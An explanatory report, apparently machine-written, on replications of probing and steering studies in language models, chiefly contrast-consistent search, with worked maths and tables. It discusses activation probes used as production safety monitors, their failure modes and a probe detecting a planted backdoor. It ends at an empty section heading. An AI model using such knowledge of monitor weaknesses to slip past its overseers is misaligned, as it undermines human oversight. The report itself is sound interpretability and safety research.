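# The replication record of probing and steering results in language models

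## What are probes and steering vectors, and what counts as replication?

Probing and steering both use a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is one that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to change what it writes. Since 2022, researchers have reported that they can determine from activations whether a statement is true, even with a method such as contrast-consistent search, which trains the probe without labels. They have also reported that probes can detect lies and that one vector can switch a model's refusals on or off. Others have since rerun many of these experiments, tried them on other models and tested them against stricter controls. Some of the results held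 up and others did not.

The answer matters in practice because developers have begun to rely on these techniques. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they add very little cost, since the monitored model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the bill. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic adds in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that inspect activations are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Yet many monitoring techniques are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*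 (2026) warns that their limits are poorly understood. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a steering vector that stops working raises no error, so the failure can go unnoticed.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at a full stop can pick up information about a city named earlier in the sentence. A small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

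Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running vector at each token is the residual stream. If a₁ and m₁ stand for what the attention part and the MLP of the first layer add, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer L is

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next one. Steering is possible because of this additive design: a vector that a researcher adds from outside enters the stream in the same way as the output of any layer.

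An activation is the value of h for one token at one layer. A sentence of 20 tokens yields 640 activations in Pythia-6.9B, so anyone who trains a probe must choose which ones to use. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, on a prompt that ended with a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada"). They copied the activations from this run, one at a time, into a run of the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect, and for this model they chose to probe the full stop at layer 15.

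### One vector as probe and as steering vector

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the statement is true. Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and stressed that they leave the model unchanged. Probes measure only how well a flat boundary separates the classes at a given layer.

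A simpler way to get w, called the difference in means, needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones.

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, and gave these values for four statements:

| Statement | Activation h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (4, 1) | 7 | 0.999 |
| Toronto is in Canada (true) | (2, 3) | 3 | 0.953 |
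| Tokyo is in Poland (false) | (1, 0) | −3 | 0.047 |
| Toronto is in Poland (false) | (−1, 2) | −7 | 0.001 |

The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 1), so the difference in means is v = (3, 1). Using v as the weights w and setting b = −6 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The first statement then scores 3×4 + 1×1 − 6 = 7, and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

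The same v can steer. Steering replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, "Tokyo is in Poland" moves from (1, 0) to (4, 1), which is exactly the activation of "Tokyo is in Japan", and every later layer receives the vector that the true statement would have produced. With α = 0.5 it lands at (2.5, 0.5), and the probe's output rises to 0.88. A negative α pushes true statements towards false.

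The right steering strength α is hard to transfer between models because their activations differ in length. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how chat models talk about themselves, used α = 2 on three models whose activations had typical lengths of about 2, 12 and 50. With that α, a steering vector of length 1 would be as long as the activation in the first model but only a twenty-fifth as long in the last. If a steering result doesn't replicate in a new model, a badly scaled α is one of the first explanations to rule out.

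### Accuracy, AUROC and the choice of data

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of a threshold, such as p = 0.5. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

A probe can have a high AUROC but low accuracy. Suppose that on four new statements every score is 8 points higher than in the table, so the true statements score 15 and 11 and the false ones 5 and 1. The probe now classifies all four as true and its accuracy drops to 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because each true statement still outscores each false one. If the true statements had instead scored 15 and 5 and the false ones 11 and 1, three of the four true–false pairs would be in the right order, for an AUROC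 of 0.75. Researchers like AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold they choose. But a working monitor needs a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that the old threshold will still fit new data.

The meaning of a score also depends on the data used to fit and test the probe. Researchers fit the probe on training data, often use separate validation data to pick a threshold or a layer, and report results on test data used in neither step. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, a good score may reflect a confounder, a property that happened to accompany truth in that source. Out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the training data, are a harder test. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B,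 the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is reversed for their negations ("is not in"), so a probe fitted there on the plain statements alone would tend to rank the negated ones backwards. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe for Gemini, when trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones.

### Reading information out and showing that the model uses it

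Even a perfect score on every test set would not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose the later layers of the two-number model receive the activation h only through the sum u·h, with u = (−1, 3). For the four statements, in the order of the table, that sum is −1, 7, −1 and 7. It differs between Tokyo and Toronto but is the same for true and false statements about the same city. The model's output therefore can't depend on whether a statement is true, even though the probe classifies all four correctly.

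Steering has no effect on this model's output either. Since u·v = −3 + 3 = 0, adding any multiple of v leaves the later layers' input unchanged. The probe's score still rises by 10 for every unit of α, because the experimenter has moved the activation along the probe's weights. Evidence that steering works therefore has to be a change in the model's output, not a higher probe score.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) observed that researchers had interpreted good probe performance in several ways, and that some took a linear probe to reveal the features a model uses. Barez and colleagues reject that inference, since an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They accept a probe as evidence that information is present, and as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. One such test is to delete the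 part of the activation that lies along w and check whether behaviour changes. Another is steering. Neither test is conclusive, because a model may hold the same information in a second place, so that a deletion changes nothing, and a steering vector may work by disturbing several features at once.

Two probes can classify statements about equally well but differ widely in how much their directions change a model's output. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe by logistic regression and another by difference in means on the same city statements, then used each direction to try to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish words as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means direction scored 0.77, although the two probes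 classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, to predict whether the model would answer a trivia question wrongly. The best AUROC for each model ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. Steering along the corresponding direction, at six strengths, corrected none of the wrong answers. They write that either the direction only correlates with errors without causing them, or their intervention, at one layer and one token position, was too crude. The test was also hard to pass, because a vector that marks an answer as wrong can't supply a fact the model never learned.

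For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can read information from a model, even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others on models with a planted backdoor, where a direction computed from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a monitor doesn't need to explain the model, but its signal must persist when the inputs change, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a signal the model never relies on.

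### Kinds of replication and the four verdicts

*The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi, 2026) summarises computer scientists' standard vocabulary for repeated studies. A reproduction is a new team running the identical set-up, and a replication is a new team using a different one. For probing and steering, it is useful to distinguish studies by what they change. A reproduction of the city result would use LLaMA-2-13B, the original statements and the original method to check whether the same numbers come out. It can expose a bug or a lucky seed, but it cannot show that the finding is general. Replication on new models tests whether the effect occurs in language models generally or only in the LLaMA-2 family, the only one Marks and Tegmark studied. Replication on new data keeps the model and changes the statements or the prompts.

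A critic can also accept all of a paper's numbers and dispute their interpretation. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". An experiment that did distinguish them might confirm all their accuracy figures and still show that "truth direction" is the wrong name. Comparisons with control tasks and random baselines often challenge the interpretation of a result in the same way.

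Most studies mix these kinds of replication, and readers can't see the mix from the word "replication" alone. In *Replication Studies*, Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026) addressed this problem for data visualisation research by comparing 86 replications with their originals on eight aspects of design and rating each aspect identical, similar or different. For a probing study, the corresponding aspects would include the model, the statements, the prompt wording, the layer and token position, the training method and the metric.

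Researchers are just as loose in judging whether a replication succeeded. Destefanis and colleagues reviewed ten recent replications in software engineering. Five had verdicts of "partial" or "mixed", two were successes, one was a failure, one was inconclusive and one gave no verdict. Four of the ten did not make the basis for their judgement clear. Destefanis and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which replications involving the original researchers reported confirmation about eight times as often as those by outsiders. Their first recommendation is to state the criteria for judging a replication before looking at the results.

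This report uses four verdicts for claims about probes and steering vectors. A claim has *held up* only if independent researchers found the effect again, at a similar size, on models or data beyond the original ones, and no control has explained it away. A claim is *narrowed* if the effect is much weaker when retested, or appears in only some of the models, statements or settings the claim covered. It is *reinterpreted* if the measurements replicate but further tests show that they do not support the original explanation. It has *failed* if a sound test within the scope of the claim finds nothing beyond chance. A null result does not count as a failure if α was badly scaled or the layer was chosen arbitrarily. A paper usually makes several claims, so its accuracy figures can hold up even if its account of what the probe detects does not.

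## Do the accuracy figures for contrast-consistent search hold up?

Most probes learn from labelled examples, but contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reported that CCS answered yes–no questions correctly 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. Later experiments also found high accuracy on the easier datasets, but untrained probes scored far above 50% on some of the same data, and a standard statistical method came close to CCS. The original tests used equal numbers of questions with each answer, and accuracy falls when one answer is much more common. Proofs and experiments now also address the separate question of whether the probe detects truth or some other feature that fits the same constraints.

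### How the method works

Burns and colleagues wanted correct answers from models whose text might be false. A model trained to imitate people can repeat their mistakes, and one trained on human ratings can learn mistakes that the raters miss. CCS relies on logical consistency instead of labels, since "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

The researcher first turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each, written h⁺ for the "yes" text and h⁻ for the "no" text.

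The most obvious difference between h⁺ and h⁻ is that one comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No". To stop the probe from simply detecting that word, the researcher subtracts the average h⁺ activation from each h⁺ and the average h⁻ activation from each h⁻, so that both sets average zero. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they say CCS needs the subtraction to work at all. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) replaces the subtraction with a more thorough procedure, LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to tell the two endings apart.

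A linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

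| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Because training can settle on different solutions from different starting weights, Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checked whether the result was above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, which happens exactly when

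w·(h⁺ − h⁻) > 0

The constant b cancels, so the answer depends only on the difference between the two activations along the direction w. Much of what later experiments found follows from this.

The method still used labels to decide which side of the probe means "true". The first two rows of the table have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so training can't distinguish a probe that is right about every question from one that is wrong about every question. Burns and colleagues scored the test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose the side without labels. If statements A and B fall on opposite sides, then "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true, so the side where "A or B" falls is the true side. This works only if the model can evaluate compound statements, and the reported accuracies don't use it.

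Labeling a probe's two sides "true" and "false" in whichever way scores higher barely helps a probe that guesses independently on each question. On a test set of 400 questions, it would raise the expected score from 50% to about 52%. But a probe that got 25% right would be reported at 75%, which matters for the choice of baseline.

### The original result

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering review sentiment, news topics, story endings, logical entailment between sentences and general question answering. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. Each dataset had about nine versions of the prompt.

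Burns and colleagues' main baseline was zero-shot answering, in which the model assigns probabilities to the two possible answers. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This calibration raised the baseline's accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained a supervised probe by logistic regression as a ceiling. The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

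| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Principal component analysis | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean (%) | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

Burns and colleagues calculate a standard error of at most about 0.8 points for such averages, so the four-point gain is unlikely to be due to which questions they sampled. But the gain depends heavily on which models they chose. T5 improved by 12.7 points, while the average gain over the other four models was less than two points. On RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the zero-shot baseline. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much from one prompt wording to another, which was a steadier advantage.

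They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with a series of absurdly wrong answers. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This contrast comes from one model, and the prefix made little difference to most of the others. Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may reflect an unfamiliar prompt format rather than a model that imitates falsehoods while still representing the truth.

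### The random-probe baseline

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J with a modified version of the original code. Roger used ten seeds and kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. One result strengthened the original claim. Burns and colleagues had trained a separate probe on each dataset and shown that many of these probes transferred well to other datasets. Roger trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it was not significantly less accurate than the separate ones. CCS was therefore picking up something the datasets had in common rather than a different quirk in each.

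The original paper did not compare CCS with untrained probes. Roger gave probes the same random starting weights as CCS and measured their accuracy without training them. They averaged about 75% on some easy datasets.

The rule w·(h⁺ − h⁻) > 0 helps to explain this. Suppose truth is the largest remaining difference between the two halves of each pair after normalisation. The gaps h⁺ − h⁻ then point in roughly one direction when the answer is "yes" and in the opposite direction when it is "no". Almost any w will put most of the "yes" questions on one side and most of the "no" questions on the other. Half of these random probes will get the sides reversed, but the scoring method corrects that with the test labels.

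Burns agreed in the comments under Roger's post that future work should compare probes with random ones instead of with 50% accuracy. But Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns also objected to the statement that CCS beat them "not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%.

Fry and colleagues ran a broader, independent comparison on five datasets, using activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Random probes averaged 63.9%, CCS 71% and supervised probes 86.7%. Random probes therefore achieved about two thirds of CCS's apparent advantage over a coin flip without any training. Results again varied widely. On film reviews, with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder (the part that reads the input), random probes scored 79% and CCS 92%. On GPT-Neo, CCS averaged 55.1% and random probes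 56.0%, so training did not improve average accuracy there. Random probes do less well on harder datasets, as Burns said, but CCS often does little better than they do on those.

Fry and colleagues' average accuracy for CCS is almost the same as the original 71.2%, but this is a coincidence, because they used different models and half as many datasets. Their work replicates the general pattern but does not reproduce the 71.2% figure.

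### Twenty orthogonal probes

Roger's results suggest that many different directions separate true from false answers, which makes it unclear which one a researcher should trust. Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second with a direction orthogonal to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on up to 20. Average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA. For probes trained on all the datasets, accuracy fell from 92% with the first direction to 91% with the second.

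Roger concluded that models contain many truth-like features and that CCS finds only one of them. This would weaken the hope Burns expressed when presenting the method, that a model has only a few such features and that a little extra information would be enough to identify its beliefs. Roger argued that with 20 candidates that can also be combined, identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 yes-or-no facts.

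Burns accepted the measurements but disputed the conclusion, and said that the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction. Many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, so orthogonal probes may still sort the examples into the same two groups.

Two probes can have orthogonal weights and still agree on every statement. In an example adapted from one Roger gave in the discussion, every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number is perfectly accurate, and so is a probe that uses only the second, though their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. Deleting the first number would not affect the second probe. Similarly, deleting the first CCS direction in UnifiedQA left the next probe almost as accurate.

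The accuracy figures limit how much the first two UnifiedQA probes can differ. If one is wrong on 8% of questions and the other on 9%, they can disagree on at most 17%, because they give the same answer whenever both are right. This limit doesn't apply to questions that humans can't label, which are the ones CCS was meant for. Testing Burns's explanation would require comparing the 20 probes' answers question by question, preferably on unfamiliar data, rather than comparing only their accuracy.

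When Roger also deleted the difference in means between true and false statements, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is "functionally" one truth-like feature. But another commenter constructed artificial data with two independent features that each predicted the label, and found that deleting the difference in means made both useless to a linear probe. The experiment therefore can't distinguish one feature from several. It does show, as Burns conceded, that the CCS direction is a poor choice for deletion experiments because other directions still carry most of the same information.

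### Overconfident outputs on new questions

The CCS loss is meant to reward a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities, so a natural check is the loss on questions outside the training set. Roger compared it with the best loss available to a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same p. With p⁺ = p⁻ = p, the loss becomes

L = (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

The slope of this curve is 10p − 4, which is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. (The first term is misprinted as (2p² − 1)² in a footnote to Roger's post, but the footnote's values for p and L are correct.) Trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss higher than 0.2 on test questions.

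A probe can have a poor loss and still answer correctly. If it gives the "yes" text a probability of 0.95 and the "no" text 0.85, it rates two contradictory statements as likely true, and its loss is 1.36. But the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.85 is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the answer is still "yes". Roger found many cases of this kind, which produced a bump around 0.5 in the distribution of outputs.

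The first figure in the original paper, a histogram of the probe's outputs for UnifiedQA on a dataset about causes and effects, came from the training data, but neither the caption nor the text said so. Burns acknowledged the omission and said that the final conference version had corrected it. Burns also argued that the distinction between training and test data matters less for a method without labels, because a researcher can train on the very questions that need answers. One commenter objected that most unsupervised learning papers have a test set.

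Burns's argument is reasonable if CCS only sorts questions into two groups, but it doesn't justify reading p as a probability. Fry and colleagues trained CCS on the encoder and on the decoder (the part that writes the output) of a smaller UnifiedQA model, using a set of general yes–no questions. The outputs were much more confident for the encoder, but accuracy was 52.3% there and 97.8% for the decoder. They recommend abandoning the language of probability for CCS.

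### GPT-J and the released code

GPT-J is the only one of the six original models that writes text purely from left to right, as today's chat models do, and CCS reached just 61.7% on it. Roger found that CCS's accuracy on GPT-J depends on how the prompt ends. Adding a full stop after the answer made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate when it used the last layer, as the original paper did. Supervised probes still worked, and applying CCS eight layers earlier recovered much of the lost accuracy. The added text did not affect CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA's encoder.

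Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a model like GPT-J mainly contains information for predicting the next token. If the text has just ended with an answer, whether that answer was right may affect what comes next. After "Mark for this question:", the most useful information may be quite different. The resulting advice is to use a middle layer, and Burns saw a similarity with the paper's own finding that middle layers worked better with misleading prompts.

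Errors in the released code complicate the GPT-J figure further. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of problems for anyone reusing the code, covers two versions. One is a zip file with the code that Burns and colleagues used for their experiments, and the other is a repository on GitHub. The errors in the repository include:

- a missing indentation in the training loop, since fixed
- a missing σ in the linear probe, without which its outputs are not probabilities
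- a command-line parser that doesn't work
- no rescaling of the activations by default, which matters a great deal if training penalises large weights even slightly

These could easily make a reproduction fail for reasons unrelated to the claim, but they aren't evidence against the published numbers, because the experiments used the other version.

The zip file has fewer serious errors. Its instructions include a command that doesn't run, and some of its directory handling fails. Its code also added a space and an end-of-text token to GPT-J's prompts when it should have added nothing, which is the error most likely to affect a result. GPT-J is sensitive to the last tokens of its prompts, so its published figure may well have been different without this error, though the list gives no corrected value.

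The same list includes criticisms of several choices in the experiments. Burns and colleagues normalised the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so test activations, but not test labels, influenced the averages they subtracted. They also rescaled each activation by a typical vector length, whereas the main text of the paper describes dividing each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation. An appendix to the current version describes the rescaling they used.

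### Principal component analysis on contrast pairs

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the gaps h⁺ − h⁻ and used the resulting direction as a probe. The first version of their paper reported a mean accuracy of 69.2% for this probe, compared with 71.2% for CCS. The current version reports 70.1% for the PCA probe. They presented the result as evidence that truth is a prominent feature in the activations. It also implies that the new loss added little to the average accuracy, and that most of it came from the contrast pairs and their normalisation.

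The similarity is less surprising once the variance is written out. Let s⁺ = w·h⁺ and s⁻ = w·h⁻ be the scores of the two texts in a direction w of length 1. Both have an average of zero after normalisation, so the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when s⁺ and s⁻ have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair with scores of 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, a pair with 2 and 2 contributes nothing, and a hesitant pair with 0.5 and −0.5 contributes 1. PCA thus rewards nearly the same things as the CCS loss, and has a direct solution that doesn't depend on a random start. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit Nora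 Belrose and colleagues with this way of breaking down the variance.

In the experiments by Fry and colleagues, PCA scored slightly higher than CCS, 73.1% to 71%. That gap deserves little weight because it comes from a few large differences, some favoring PCA and others CCS. On news topics with DeBERTa, PCA scored 82.5% and CCS exactly 50%. On Amazon reviews with UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS scored 94% and PCA 77%. Fry and colleagues also tried other losses, found that more than one did about as well as CCS, and concluded that the contrast-pair data drive its success.

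There is a limit to this conclusion, though. Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, a left-to-right model. When they took the activation at the answer itself, PCA roughly matched CCS on most datasets. When they took it one token later, at the full stop, PCA fell close to chance on three datasets where CCS still did well:

| Dataset (activation at the full stop) | CCS, median | PCA |
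|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% |

On the city statements, PCA's second component, the direction with the next-largest variance, still reached 97% accuracy. Truth was not the first component because something else varied more between the two halves of each pair at that position. At the answer token, where Burns and colleagues worked, truth is usually the largest difference, so the choice of method matters little. At other positions, the CCS loss can improve accuracy.

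The accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS) depends more on its confidence loss than on the consistency loss it is named after. Schouten and Bloem retrained CCS on five datasets with one half of the loss removed, using a version of the confidence loss that treats "true" and "false" symmetrically. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. A probe can easily satisfy the consistency loss in any direction where the activations barely vary, since both scores are then close to zero. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, where opposite scores are informative.

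### Equal numbers of "yes" and "no"

The original datasets were all balanced, so "yes" was the right answer to half the questions. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a forum post that began as an attempt to replicate the original paper, identifies this balance as a hidden assumption of the method. The assumption comes from normalising the two halves of the contrast pairs separately.

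Suppose that a probe already has the ideal direction. Before normalisation, the gap s⁺ − s⁻ for each question is positive when the answer is "yes" and negative when it is "no", but its size varies between questions. Normalisation subtracts a separate average from each half, so it subtracts the average gap from every gap.

| Correct answers | Gaps before | Average gap | Gaps after | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
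| 2 yes, 2 no | 5, 1, −2, −4 | 0 | 5, 1, −2, −4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 5, 4, 1, −2 | 2 | 3, 2, −1, −4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 yes | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2 of 4 |

When the answers are balanced, the average gap in this example is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. When three out of four answers are "yes", the subtraction turns the weakest "yes" into a "no", and the probe gets 75% right, no better than answering "yes" every time. When every answer is "yes", the subtraction removes what separated the true statements from the false ones, and accuracy falls to 50%. PCA on contrast pairs has the same weakness because it uses the same normalised activations.

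The method tolerated more imbalance on real datasets than in the example. The post reports that on film reviews, performance fell considerably at a split of 20 to 80. Both accuracy and AUROC fell, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem. On an entailment dataset, performance fell considerably only at 10 to 90. Such splits are unusual in benchmarks but common in monitoring. For example, the answer to whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic should nearly always be "no". A researcher could restore the balance by discarding some questions, but would need to know the answers to choose which ones.

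The original comparison with zero-shot answering does not show this problem, because the calibrated baseline also assumes that each answer is correct half the time.

### Newer models and harder questions

CCS works well on clear factual statements in at least one newer left-to-right model, Llama-2-7B. Schouten and Bloem found median accuracies of 99% or more at the answer token for statements about cities, Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. But the medians were 50% for entailment and 55% for causes and effects, and the result on several datasets depended on the random seed.

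*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Burns and Roger, used CCS as a baseline for a new method that also needs no labels. The new method searches for a set of answers that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other, then fine-tunes the model on them. The paper compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 models, which had to check solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), spot common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

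| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | New method | Fine-tuning on benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53% | 68% | 66% |

CCS again beat zero-shot answering, by a wide margin on the mathematics problems and by three points on the other two tasks. These figures overstate how well CCS does without labels, because Wen and colleagues reported the best layer and the better of the two sides, and both choices require labels. But the new method also has an advantage, since it can change the whole model, while CCS only fits one direction to existing activations. A supervised probe on the same activations would show how much of CCS's shortfall comes from training without labels and how much from using a linear probe.

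## Does contrast-consistent search find what a model knows?

A probe can answer most benchmark questions correctly and still track something other than the model's knowledge, because the two may coincide on those questions. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS should find knowledge because a model's knowledge should be logically consistent and few other features in its activations would be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss equally well. They also trained CCS probes that detected a random word or a fictional character's opinion. The claim is therefore reinterpreted. CCS is accurate on ordinary benchmarks, but it finds whatever differs most between the two halves of the contrast pairs, which is often but not always truth. Probes trained with labels have been better at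 recovering correct answers that a model doesn't give.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

The first theorem is easy to prove with an example. Whether a question has an even number of words has nothing to do with truth. If h is 1 when the number is even and 0 when it is odd, a probe can output p⁺ = h for the "yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "no" text.

| Question | Right answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Probe's answer |
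|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Is Tokyo in Poland? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The consistency loss is (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero. Both terms are squares, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h. It has a perfect loss, yet it reports only whether the word count is even, and gets half the questions wrong. Nothing in the proof depends on what h stands for. (The outputs of a real probe lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it can approach a loss of zero but not reach it.)

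The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any other labelling of the questions, there is a second probe that has the same loss and gives those labels. The second probe replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the first probe's answer differs from the desired label. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, which mean "yes", become 0.1 and 0.8, which mean "no". Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss, which is low only when at least one output is near zero, falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 for both pairs.

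These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Truth is also a yes-or-no feature, so the theorems would hold even if CCS found truth every time. They do show that a low loss alone is no evidence that a probe detects knowledge. The feature a probe finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and only experiments can identify it.

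### "Banana" and "Shed"

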